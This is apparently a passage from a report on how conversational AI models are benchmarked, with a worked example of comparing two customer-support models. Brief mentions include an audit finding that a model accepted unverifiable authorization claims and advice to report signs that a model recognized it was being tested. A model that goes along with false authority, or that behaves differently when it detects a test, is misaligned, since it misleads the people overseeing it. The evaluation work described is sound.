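The Intelligence Index illustrates current practice because its publisher, Artificial Analysis, documents how it runs every test. The table classifies the nine tests in version 5.0.1, from November 2026, using the descriptions in the publisher's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.2, a minor update, still has nine tests.

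| What the model does | Tests | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one reply to one prompt | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf | 30% |
| Converses with a scripted, simulated or real user | None | 0% |
| Works through a task with tools and no user | AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, Terminal-Bench 4.0, CritPt v2, AutomationBench-AA | 70% |

AA-Briefcase tests agents on long office projects and allows up to 500 steps per task. The instructions tell the agent, "You cannot interact with the user during the task." Instead of asking a question, as a chat model could, the agent has to make an assumption and record it in a summary at the end.

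AA-Briefcase has no user, but it still required a decision about whose earlier work a model should continue from. Each project runs over several weeks, and later tasks build on earlier ones. Models complete every task in a separate run, and a later task may come with files that are the same for all models. This amounts to a fixed history, so a model that made a bad spreadsheet in the first week never has to work with it in the third.

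The index did include a simulated user for about a year. It used two successors to τ-bench, one set in telecom support and the other in banking.

| | τ²-Bench Telecom | τ³-Banking |
|---|---|---|
| Period in the index | September 2025 to June 2026 | June to September 2026 |
| Simulated customer | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5.4 Mini |
| Tasks | 114 | 97 |
| Runs of each task | 3 | 5 |
| Maximum steps | 100 | 200 |

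Artificial Analysis chose Qwen3 to simulate the customer in its telecom test partly because the same version would remain available, so results from different months could be compared. Nine months later it had a new test with a new simulated customer. If one company with full control of its own protocol changes the simulator that quickly, a group of competing developers would find it even harder to keep one fixed.

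In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, in which agents complete workflows across simulated business software such as Gmail and Salesforce. Artificial Analysis said in its announcement that the new test covered broader workflows, and that the test's private tasks raised the share of the index based on private questions or answers from 40% to 45%. The announcement contained no criticism of the simulated customer.

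Artificial Analysis still runs the conversation tests τ³-Banking and HealthBench on new models, but does not count them in its headline score. In HealthBench, a model receives a health conversation and writes the next reply. Artificial Analysis uses only the single-turn version of IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, even though a multi-turn version exists.

Developers' announcements point the same way. In 2025, OpenAI published MultiChallenge scores for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The opening of its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level maths), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws). The evidence on how the model communicates includes a testimonial from John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, who says that developers find GPT-6 Astra easier to follow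 during coding work. That may be true, but it can't be compared with a rival model's score. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* likewise introduces that model through its strength in coding, finance and the sciences.

Developers test more than they mention at the start of an announcement, and their safety assessments include how models behave with users. Anthropic ran an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic designed the audit and compared the model with other Claude models, so a buyer can't use the results to compare Claude with GPT or Gemini.

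### What formal bodies have covered

Competing developers can agree on a chat test if it has only one turn. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks for chat systems. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the working group behind AILuminate, and that the group has tested 109 models.

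MLCommons describes version 1.0 as including "a safety assessment standard". The test has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private, and a fixed set of models evaluates the replies. A system's grade depends on how often its replies break the rules compared with a reference system's. "Good" means half to one and a half times as often, and "Poor" means more than three times as often.

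Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark covers only exchanges of one prompt and one reply, so MLCommons left out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. It gives bias as an example. A model could earn a good grade and still comply with a dangerous request after the user had repeated it five times.

Grading against a reference system would also work less well for conversations. If a strict grader flags twice as many replies from every system as it should, each system's ratio to the reference system stays the same, and so do most grades. A simulated user's influence would cancel out in this way only if the user made conversations equally difficult for the tested system and the reference system, and nobody has shown that simulated users do this.

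MLCommons has since drafted a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It has also set up groups to work on agents and on tests with several kinds of media, but it lists none for multi-turn chat. The new standard it says it is developing covers the reliability of agents.

Government and international bodies have worked at a more general level. NIST's January 2026 draft recommends practices for automated benchmarks in general. The ISO/IEC 42001 standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems, and a company can meet them without running any particular chat test. In 2022, ISO and IEC published a specification for measuring performance, but it covers classifiers, whose outputs an evaluator can check against a list of correct labels.

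### One format for seven benchmarks

Some researchers have tried to make existing benchmarks run in the same way. UniDial-EvalKit, a toolkit that Jia and colleagues released in March 2026, addresses differences in which turns the benchmarks grade, which graders and metrics they use, and how they combine the grades.

The toolkit converts every benchmark to one data format. Each conversation becomes a record with a setting for whether the model continues from its own replies or from those in the transcript. Each message in the record has a role, text, a reference answer if one exists, a setting for whether to grade it, and a list of metrics. For the nut-allergy conversation, an evaluator would choose the transcript's replies, turn on grading for the last reply only, and use the yes-or-no question about nuts as the metric.

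This is a useful way to write down a protocol because it makes evaluators state choices that papers often leave unclear. But the toolkit has unified the kinds of test that were easiest to unify. It has no setting for who plays the user. All the user's messages are written in advance, and Jia and colleagues list a user simulator as future work. Of the seven benchmarks they converted, only Multi-IF lets the model continue from its own replies.

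Conversion can also hide how many questions share a conversation, which matters for the statistics. The toolkit's summary lists LoCoMo as 1,986 dialogues, one for each question.

The toolkit's settings may also have affected the results. Jia and colleagues took the minimum over the turns of each conversation and limited replies to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. They allowed 4,096 tokens for MemoryCode, which tests programming. The table shows five of the seven benchmarks, with means worked out from all the published scores. (The paper's own averages are up to 1.1 points lower, for no stated reason.)

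| | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryCode | 34.1 | 26.0 | 44.9 | 34.1 | 31.9 |
| LoCoMo | 62.1 | 59.3 | 69.3 | 66.0 | 42.9 |
| MT-Bench-101 | 93.6 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| SafeDialBench | 61.3 | 54.0 | 34.0 | 46.9 | 49.9 |
| Multi-IF | 68.9 | 64.2 | 26.3 | 31.8 | 26.9 |
| Mean of all seven | 66.1 | 62.4 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 51.3 |
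| Mean without Multi-IF | 65.6 | 62.1 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 55.4 |

GLM-5 came first on MemoryCode, which had the looser token limit, and on LoCoMo, where answers are short. It came last on MT-Bench-101, SafeDialBench and Multi-IF. Its score of 26 on Multi-IF is probably not a good measure of its ability, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 63 on the third and hardest turn in 2024. Taking the minimum over turns can explain only part of the gap, because the third turn usually has the lowest score. A more likely cause is that the 1,024-token limit cut replies short. If reasoning counts towards that limit, a model that reasons at length has few tokens left for its answer.

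This pattern doesn't prove that the limit was the cause, because Qwen3-Max-Thinking is also a reasoning model and it came first. The limit may have affected models differently, or something else may have gone wrong. Running Multi-IF again without the limit would settle the question, but Jia and colleagues don't report doing so. They defend the limit by arguing that slow, long-winded models give users a worse experience. That is reasonable to measure, but a single score can't show whether a model failed to follow instructions or reached the limit.

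The overall ranking stays the same without Multi-IF, but GLM-5's gap to the leader shrinks from 10.3 points to 4.9. Multi-IF also separated the five models best, with a discriminability of 0.43. If the limit caused most of the gap, part of that separation comes from the toolkit's settings.

Jia and colleagues warn that their scores may differ from those in the original papers because of the new format, the stricter rule for combining turns and other settings. For now, this attempt at unification gives readers of Multi-IF results one more set of scores that don't match the others. It will help only if other evaluators adopt the same settings.

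### New conversations for 26 benchmarks

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, takes the opposite approach by keeping what earlier benchmarks set out to measure and replacing their conversations. The researchers reduced 26 benchmarks about AI's effects on people, some existing and some newly submitted, to 809 yes-or-no criteria. Of these, 460 describe something a model should do, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as making value judgments for them.

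GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three scenarios for each criterion, each with a teenage and an adult version. That makes 4,854 conversations per model, or 48,540 for ten. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, and another model judged the finished conversation.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used a compromise between a scripted simulated user and a free one, in which each scenario sets the user's goals for particular turns but not the wording. In one example, a learner asks the model to choose between a design course and a programming course, and at turn three has to stress that the enrolment deadline is close. Every model gets the same pressure, but the user's message still fits the model's previous reply. In a trial on 48 scenarios, repeated conversations differed 6.1% of the time in which planned goals they covered when the simulated user had these instructions, and 18.9% of the time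 when it didn't. Developers of other conversation tests could use this technique on any subject.

The models did what they should in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided what they shouldn't do in only 53.1%. These rates don't reflect ordinary use, because the simulated user was instructed to provoke a failure and to change tactics after a refusal. Experts who reviewed 86 of the conversations for Archiwaranguprok and colleagues rated the pressure on the model as significant or extreme in 71% of them. Claude Sonnet 5 played the simulated user and was also one of the ten tested models, so some conversations had it in both roles.

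Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the ranking of models changed with the benchmark, the user's age group and how the scores were weighted. Across the ten models, scores for desirable behaviour spanned 15.9 points, while those for avoiding undesirable behaviour spanned 38.6. Any rule that gives more weight to avoidance therefore has a large effect on the ranking. Two ordinary ways of averaging the scores can also produce different rankings.

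| | Does what it should | Avoids what it shouldn't | Average over all 809 criteria | Average of the two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 45% | 62.1% | 60.0% |
| Model B | 63% | 60% | 61.7% | 61.5% |

Model A leads if every criterion counts equally, because more of the criteria concern desirable behaviour. Model B leads if desirable and undesirable behaviour count equally. Both weightings are defensible, and neither follows from the data. So even though one team fixed the tasks, the user, the grader and the conversation length for all ten models, it couldn't offer a single ranking that held under every reasonable weighting.

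The judge also adds uncertainty. A majority of the experts agreed with its verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. If the judge makes more errors on some models than on others, those errors could easily change the order of models with similar scores.

### Weighing the explanations

Technical difficulty explains why protocols differ better than it explains why none has become standard. Artificial Analysis ran tests with simulated customers for a year by choosing one simulator and applying it to every model. MT-Bench became popular despite well-documented faults in its grader. A protocol can become standard without being correct if it is good enough for developers to accept and familiar enough for readers to expect.

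Cost is a weaker explanation than it seems. A τ-bench shop task cost $0.61 in 2024. As of September 2026, Artificial Analysis lists the average cost per task of its index as $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. τ-bench conversations would cost more with newer models, but evaluators evidently pay several dollars per task when they think a test is worthwhile. Cost does explain why they use so few real people.

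There is direct evidence that multi-turn benchmarks saturate, and that this makes it hard for any test to last long enough to become standard. Other kinds of tests also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led the June version of the Intelligence Index with 60, and the model scored 50 on a September version with harder tests. A standard for conversations would need the same regular updates, and someone would have to pay for them. Scale has revised MultiChallenge once, and as far as the published record shows, nobody regularly updates MT-Bench-101.

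Developers are free to choose which tests they report and how to run them, and they have used different graders for MultiChallenge. The evidence doesn't show why they make these choices. OpenAI had a respectable reason to replace a grader that it considered inaccurate. A company can also drop a test because it has become uninformative or because a rival scores higher, and the public record looks the same in both cases. Weak norms across the field make such choices easier. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks which found that only 16% included any statistical testing and about 22% never defined what they claimed to measure.

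Private usage data probably also matter, though this is an inference. A company with hundreds of millions of users can give two versions of a model to random groups and see which group comes back more often or complains less, so it has little need for a public test of conversation. Saved logs alone are less useful because, as *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out, they can't show how the user would have responded if the model had asked a question instead of answering. This limits outside researchers who work from old transcripts much more than it limits developers who can run new experiments.

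Of the possible reasons, the shift to agents is the most clearly documented. Tests without a user make up 70% of the Intelligence Index, a workflow test replaced its last conversation test, and MLCommons is working on a standard for agents. These tests are practical because a program can often check whether the code runs or the right record changed. They also match what companies now sell. But this shift happened mostly in 2026, so it can't explain why no standard emerged in 2024 or 2025.

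The most plausible explanation combines these causes in sequence. MT-Bench stopped being useful before developers had agreed on a replacement. Its possible successors differed in their choice of user, history and grader, and no publisher had enough influence to settle those differences. By the time better tests existed, the companies and the main public index had shifted their focus to agents. The timing supports this explanation, but nobody has interviewed developers about their choices or published their internal discussions.

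### Whether one standard would be desirable

Conversations have different purposes, and a reply that serves one can fail another. Suppose a student enters the snowball problem and the model replies "five hours". Laban and Hayashi's scoring would count that as a success. ImpactBench counts completing a student's task without any instruction as harmful, and would rate a model higher if it asked the student how melting affects the hourly total. A standard that included both tests would need a rule for deciding whether the user wants the answer or help learning to solve the problem.

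Researchers also disagree about whether a long conversation is a bad sign. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* compares two projects that measure collaboration. CollabLLM trains a model by simulating several possible continuations of each reply and rewarding replies that lead to good ones. To encourage efficiency, its reward includes a penalty for conversations that use many tokens. "Completion ≠ Collaboration" instead measures whether an agent's work keeps improving as the user puts in more effort. A long exchange that produces a much better travel plan would lose reward for its length under CollabLLM but could count as a success under "Completion ≠ Collaboration". Both positions make sense for some users. PARADISE used users' satisfaction to set the penalty for each extra turn, but a penalty that suits a telephone timetable service would probably not suit a maths tutor.

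A single test would also encourage developers to train for it. Evaluators already guard against this with private questions. MLCommons keeps 12,000 AILuminate prompts per language private, and Artificial Analysis has moved towards private test sets. Private tasks would protect a conversation test less well, because developers could also train on the simulated user. If they knew which model played the user and its instructions, they could train on thousands of practice conversations with it and learn its habits, such as giving away too much in the first message. Scores would then rise without any benefit to people who behave differently. A standard could keep the simulator secret as well, but then outsiders couldn't check how realistic it was.

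These are good arguments against a single set of tasks with a single score, but they are much weaker against shared rules for reporting. Evaluators who test different conversations can still all state who played the user, whose replies were in the history, which turns counted, what graded them and how the grades were converted into a score. The data format in UniDial-EvalKit already records most of this in machine-readable form and would only need to add a description of the user.

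Artificial Analysis sets a good example of reporting with GDP.pdf, a single-turn test on long professional documents. It uses the same tasks as Surge AI, the company that created the test, but gives the model the documents in a different way and uses a different model to grade the answers. Artificial Analysis publishes a table of these differences and states that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, so readers won't mistake a change of grader for an improvement in a model. The MultiChallenge scores from OpenAI and Scale come with no such table.

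The same example shows that reporting rules let readers see when two scores can't be compared but don't make the scores comparable. To do that, evaluators also have to publish the conversations and the verdict on each one, where privacy and the secrecy of test questions allow it. ImpactBench publishes its transcripts on a public website. If OpenAI and Scale did the same for MultiChallenge, an outsider could run all three graders on one set of GPT-4.1's replies, ask experts to settle the graders' disagreements, and find out which of the model's three scores is most accurate.

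## Running a fair comparison between two models

A broadband company is choosing between two chat models, A and B, to handle customer support. The company, its test and all figures about them are invented for illustration. Model A already answers some of the company's chats, which could unintentionally bias the comparison for or against it.

### Writing the claim first

The evaluator first writes down the claim to test: "With our policy and tools, A resolves more of the requests customers send by chat than B does." A request counts as resolved if the company's records end up correct and the customer has received the required information. The evaluator also sets the smallest lead worth acting on, here 5 points.

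Fixing the claim before testing stops the evaluator from favouring a model by choosing a measure on which it happened to win. If A and B are equally good and the evaluator tests five unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The International Network considers it best practice to agree the plan before collecting data, which is called preregistration. In its version, reviewers also approve a draft report of the results before anyone sets up the model for testing.

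Claims about customer satisfaction should be separate from claims about task success. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 simulated customer-service conversations without knowing the outcomes. The customer's task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. Only 40 conversations were rated as satisfying, and the raters hadn't taken part in the conversations themselves. Even so, a company that promises to resolve requests shouldn't use satisfaction scores to support that promise.

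### Sampling the tasks

The evaluator draws 300 requests at random from the last quarter's chats, including billing disputes, house moves and faulty routers. For each one, someone removes the personal details, writes down what the customer wants and knows, and records the correct outcome. Sampling only from chats that ended in a complaint would be unfair to A, because A handled many of those chats and the test would include too many of its failures. The same kind of selection put the six panel models in MultiChallenge at a disadvantage.

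Another 60 requests are for trying out prompts and settings. They stay out of the final test, which would otherwise favour whichever model had received more tuning on those questions. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation as a starting point. With 300 final tasks, that would require 1,000 to 1,500 in total. But the Network adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than the percentage, and 60 tasks should be enough to find instructions that both models understand.

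The evaluator also writes a single-turn version of each task, following the matched design described earlier. In the conversation, a customer says that the internet keeps dropping. When asked, the customer gives the router model, says that restarting the router didn't help, and agrees to pay for an engineer's visit. The single-turn version puts all of this in one message. It has to include the agreement to pay, because the company's policy forbids booking a paid visit without it. These versions keep the evaluator from crediting A with handling conversation better when it only understands the billing policy better.

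### Fixing the settings

Both models get the same system prompt (the standing instructions), policy, tools, token limit and number of retries. The company's existing prompt would favour A because staff have spent months adjusting it to A, so the evaluator writes a new one from the policy and tries it on the tuning tasks with both models. An equal token limit can still be unfair to a model that reasons at length, as the UniDial-EvalKit results suggested, so the evaluator raises the limit until neither model reaches it often.

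The settings also have to take effect. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) compared seven models as simulated users, but had to run Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking because their software didn't pass that setting on. They disclosed the problem, but an evaluator who missed it would have handicapped one model without knowing. The International Network warns that hosting providers may also serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, and advises checking a small run against published scores.

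### Choosing the user

Two language models play the customer, with the same instructions. Both come from companies that made neither A nor B, so neither tested model talks to a model from its own developer.

The evaluator also needs to check that the simulators follow their instructions. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the simulated user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The simulator had broken its instructions in 24.4% of the successful conversations. Across all conversations, its most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This fault lowered success by only about 4 points on average, but successful conversations with the fault had 1.06 fewer tool calls by the agent than those without it. A simulator can do part of the agent's work without changing the success rate much. The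 evaluator should count these faults separately for A and B, because a simulator that helps one model more than the other distorts the comparison.

Favouritism is harder to detect. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and accept its imperfect work. Three existing sets of simulator checks, including one adapted from SimulatorArena, missed the change. A simulator can also apply uneven standards without being told to. In the same paper, one simulator asked two agents for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. It called both results "perfect", though one agent delivered the image files and the other delivered only text prompts for making them. In the broadband test, a program checks the company's records, so a simulator's approval can't turn a failure into a pass. The simulator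 can still end a conversation before the model has corrected a mistake.

### Checking the grader against people

A language model from another company judges whether the customer received the required information. Two people then grade 200 of the same conversations, 100 from each model being compared, without seeing the model's name or the automated verdict.

This check protects against a grader that makes more mistakes on one model's replies. Suppose A and B each resolve 75% of requests, but the grader wrongly fails 2% of A's successes and 8% of B's. The measured scores are 73.5% and 69%, so A appears to lead by 4.5 points although the models are equal. The grader would still agree with people about 96% of the time overall, so the evaluator has to report agreement separately for each model. A sample of 100 conversations per model would contain about one or two errors for A and six for B.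 That difference justifies grading more conversations by hand but is too small to establish a bias.

GAUGE shows why closely matched models should be compared using a program wherever one can do the grading. Bodhwani and colleagues compared a language-model grader's ranking of 25 agents with a ranking based mainly on whether the agents had changed the right records, and found a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, the grader preferred the less successful one in 31% of pairs. Averaging four graders didn't help. Excluding pairs where the gap between the grader's scores was within its noise cut the error rate to 14.8% on the remaining pairs. Some of the 31% may not be grader error, because the success rates had standard errors of about 4 points, with roughly 148 conversations per agent. The paper also found that a Claude grader favoured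 Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a GPT grader.

### Fixing the score and the exclusions

A conversation passes only if the model resolves the request, using the claim's definition of "resolved". A task's score is the mean over its runs, and a model's score is the mean over tasks. The main result averages the scores from the two simulators, and the report also gives each one separately. Pass^4, the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed, is a secondary measure. Setting these rules in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing between the mean and pass^4 after seeing which model wins on each.

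The plan also covers conversations that go wrong. If the harness crashes, the evaluator reruns the conversation. If a model reaches its token limit, the conversation counts as a failure. If the simulated customer clearly breaks its instructions, someone who can't see which model is involved decides whether to rerun the conversation. Otherwise, an evaluator could excuse a favoured model's failures by blaming the customer. Checking only the conversations that ended abnormally would miss most problems, since 96.5% of the 1,485 failures in GAUGE ended normally.

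### The budget

The illustrative prices in this table include the tested model, the simulator or participant, and the grader.

| Part of the test | Calculation | Runs | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | 300 tasks × 2 models × 2 simulators × 4 repeats | 4,800 | $1.00 | $4,800 |
| Single-turn versions | 300 tasks × 2 models × 4 repeats | 2,400 | $0.30 | $720 |
| Conversations with people | 40 tasks × 2 models × 3 people | 240 | $10.00 | $2,400 |
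| Total | | 7,440 | | $7,920 |

The simulators cost little. At Jain and Sandhu's prices, simulating the user in 2,400 conversations would cost about $42 with Gemma 31B and $134 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adding a second simulator raises the cost mainly because A and B have to run twice as often.

The human part can follow the design Seshadri and colleagues used. Each of their participants did two harder and two easier tasks in random order, which the researchers expected to take 35 to 40 minutes. With the same workload per person, the company needs 60 people. Each person talks to A twice and B twice without knowing which is which, and never repeats a task, because practice would help whichever model came second.

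The table leaves out task preparation, which takes the most time. If preparing each task takes about 74 minutes, as long as editing a MultiChallenge draft, 300 tasks take nearly 370 hours.

A smaller version could use 100 tasks with both simulators and no repeats (400 conversations), 200 single-turn runs and 40 conversations with people (20 tasks × 2 models × 1 person). It would cost about $860 at the same prices. The standard error of A's lead would be roughly 4 to 5 points, so the test could be used to reject a much worse model but couldn't reliably separate two good ones that were close. Without repeats, it couldn't measure pass^4. The 40 human conversations might reveal an obvious fault, such as replies that customers can't follow, but couldn't confirm a ranking.

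### Working out the result

Suppose the evaluator first looks at one conversation per task for each model, all with the same simulator.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 180 | 45 |
| A fails | 30 | 45 |

A resolves 225 requests (75%) and B resolves 210 (70%). Only the 75 tasks on which they differ affect the lead:

lead = (45 − 30) / 300 = 5.0 points

standard error = √(45 + 30 − (45 − 30)²/300) / 300 = 2.9 points

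95% interval = 5.0 ± 1.96 × 2.9 = −0.6 to 10.6 points

Ignoring the pairing would have given a standard error of 3.6. Even with pairing, the interval includes zero, and an exact McNemar test gives about an 11% chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good. The company can say that A did better on these tasks, but not that A is the better model. Nor can it say that the models are equal, since the interval also includes leads of 10 points.

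More data would help, but how much depends on the source of the variation. Suppose that two-thirds of the variance in this comparison comes from luck in individual runs and one-third from real differences in which tasks each model handles well. For M tasks and N runs of each, Miller's formula then gives

standard error = √((0.0825 + 0.165/N) / M).

| Tasks | Runs per task | Conversations for both models | Standard error | Chance of detecting a real 5-point lead |
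|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 5.0 | 17% |
| 300 | 1 | 600 | 2.9 | 41% |
| 300 | 4 | 2,400 | 2.0 | 69% |
| 600 | 1 | 1,200 | 2.0 | 69% |
| 600 | 4 | 4,800 | 1.4 | 94% |

Four runs of 300 tasks are as precise as one run of 600. The extra runs require 1,200 more conversations, which cost $1,200 here, while 300 new tasks would take another 370 hours to prepare. Repeating runs can therefore be much cheaper when people have to write each task. But repeats can't bring the standard error below 1.7, and only new tasks make the test more representative of customers' requests.

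If the lead is still 5 points after four runs, the interval becomes 1.0 to 9.0. The company can then say that A resolves more requests with this simulator and these settings, although the true lead may be too small to matter.

A statistical model might get more information from the same data. NIST tested generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate each question's difficulty as well as each language model's accuracy, on 22 language models and three common benchmarks. In many cases, the mixed models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Comparing only two language models gives this method less data on each task, so the report should also include the simple paired calculation.

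### Equal settings or each model's best

The test so far gave A and B the same prompt and settings. Suppose the evaluator then tunes each model separately and runs the final tasks again. For simplicity, assume all the differences are too large to be due to chance.

| Settings | A resolves | B resolves | A's cost per conversation | B's cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 70% | $0.90 | $0.80 |
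| Best for each model | 76% | 81% | $0.95 | $1.60 |

The International Network says grading should be the same for all models, whether the evaluator uses equal settings or the best settings for each model. Equal settings show how each model would perform if the company used its shared prompt unchanged. Best settings show how each could perform after tuning, which is closer to how most companies would deploy a model. Neither arrangement is completely neutral. A shared prompt may happen to suit one model, and two companies' "medium" reasoning settings can use very different amounts of computation.

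Tuning is fair only if both models receive the same effort. The evaluator could allow each model 20 prompts, the same number of staff hours, and the same maximum price and waiting time. Otherwise the model that the staff know better gets the better prompt. The evaluator shouldn't report scores on the tuning tasks as results, because luck inflates the best prompt's score. If 20 prompts all had a true success rate of 70%, the best would score about 81% on 60 tasks, assuming independent results.

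The company can claim that A resolved more requests with equal settings and the shared prompt, and that B resolved more with best settings, after the same amount of tuning but at a higher price. It shouldn't compare A's tuned score with B's untuned one. B resolves 5 more requests per 100 but costs 65 cents more per conversation, so it saves money only if each unresolved request costs the company more than $13 in staff time and lost customers.

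### When the ranking reverses

Reversals happen in real tests. *EIBench*, a benchmark by Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), measures how well models handle a user's emotions in 213 scenarios. A simulator plays the user and updates the user's mood and trust after every reply, and the final state determines the score. The researchers ran 15 models with two different simulators. They also had people talk to pairs of anonymous models and choose the better one, which produced chess-style ratings.

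| Tested model | Score with Qwen3-Max as the user | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user | Rating from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 20.6 | 14.8 | 1487 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 | 23.3 | 1484 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 1548 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2 | 16.5 | 1606 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 13.1 | 10.6 | 1458 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.4 | 17.6 | 1471 |

Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each beat the other when it also played the user, while people rated them almost equally. Without the models that scored themselves, the two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Using unrelated simulators would therefore have avoided the clearest reversal, but Grok and MiniMax also changed places, although neither played the user. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so a few such changes could be due to chance.

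The comparison between Claude and Gemini is more worrying, because both simulators ranked Claude higher but people preferred Gemini. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 58-point lead means winning about 58% of the time. Zhu, Huang and colleagues suggest that people liked how Gemini tended to treat the problem as a shared one ("let's figure this out together"). Some of the disagreement may arise because people were choosing a model while the simulators were tracking a mood.

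Other evidence is more favourable to simulators. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users' preferences among models correlated with people's at 0.98 or higher, based on 1,855 matched comparisons from 497 participants. But a correlation can be that high even if two similar models swap ranks. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real work sessions and compared their rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The simulator that ranked the agents best appears to have put about six of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. The one with the best combined score for realism and ranking got about ten wrong, so acting more like a real user didn't guarantee a better ranking. The reference ranking isn't perfect, because a language model labelled the real users' reactions.

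Before the test, the broadband company should write down how it will interpret the results if the two simulators favor different models. Suppose model A leads by 2 points with one simulator and model B leads by 1 point with the other. If each lead has a standard error of 2 points, chance could easily explain the difference between the two results, and the company should treat the comparison as close.

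Now suppose A leads by 6 points with the first simulator and B leads by 3 with the second. The 9-point difference has a standard error of at most about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The company shouldn't average the two results and announce a winner. It should read the transcripts to find out what the simulators did differently. If the first gives the router model and fault at once while the second waits for questions, and this explains the difference, the result depends on how many customers behave in each way. With a share w like the first simulator, A's overall lead is

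6w − 3(1 − w) = 9w − 3 points,

so A leads if more than a third of customers volunteer the details. The company can estimate w from its chat logs. Without an explanation like this, it may claim only that A wins with one named simulator and B with the other.

Results from conversations with people take priority over simulator results for any claim about customers, but only if they are precise enough. Under the assumptions used above, 40 tasks with three people per model give a standard error of about 6 points. If A leads by 5 points with both simulators but B leads by 4 with people, the human interval for A's lead runs from roughly −16 to 8. That interval includes the simulators' result, so the human results don't clearly reverse the ranking. If B leads by 15 with people, the interval runs from −27 to −3, and the company should withdraw any claim that A is better for customers and say only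 that A did better with the simulators. The company would need about 2,000 human conversations to measure a 5-point lead as precisely as four simulated runs of 300 tasks would.

| Result | What the company may claim |
|---|---|
| Both simulators and people clearly favour A | A resolves more requests like these, with the tested settings |
| Both simulators favour A and the human result is uncertain | A does better with both simulators, and its lead with people is unconfirmed |
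| The simulators clearly disagree | No overall winner, but a separate result for each simulator |
| Both simulators favour A and people clearly favour B | B did better with people, and the simulators misjudged this pair |

The evaluator should compare people and simulators on the same 40 tasks, because otherwise a difference in tasks could look like a difference in users. Agreement between the simulators can't replace this comparison with people, as the Claude and Gemini results show. The participants in the broadband test are still only playing customers, so a live trial that randomly assigns real customers to A or B would give better evidence before the company commits to one.

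### What to publish

Another team should be able to repeat the comparison from this list.

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The original claim, main measure and smallest lead that matters, with dates and any later changes |
| Models | Exact versions, providers, dates of use, reasoning settings, token limits, prices and average tokens used |
| Prompts and tools | Full system prompt, policy, tool descriptions and harness version |
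| Tuning | Tuning tasks, every setting tried and the time spent on each model |
| Tasks | Source, sampling method, conversation and single-turn versions, and correct outcomes |
| Conversation | Whose replies are in the history, the maximum number of turns and what ends the conversation |
| Simulated users | Exact versions, settings and instructions, and how often each simulator broke them with each model |
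| People | Number, recruitment, language, pay, instructions and how they were assigned to tasks and models |
| Grader | Exact version, prompts and questions, and agreement with people for each model |
| Score | Rules for combining grades, results for each simulator and for people, single-turn scores, the paired table and intervals |
| Exclusions and failures | Every conversation started, with crashes, token-limit failures, reruns and exclusions counted for each model |
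| Transcripts | Every conversation with its tool calls and verdict, including failures, and a reason for anything withheld |

Jain and Sandhu give a good example of how to report exclusions. Of their 2,625 conversations, they scored 2,618, lost two to infrastructure errors, and couldn't score five because none of the criteria applied.

Much of this list matches published advice. The International Network asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings, and to keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader. It also asks them to report signs that a model recognized the test, which another team could look for in the transcripts. *EvalCards* (2025), a framework for reporting evaluations, asks for the prompts and the languages actually tested. If the company tested only in English, its result would not cover customers who write in Spanish.

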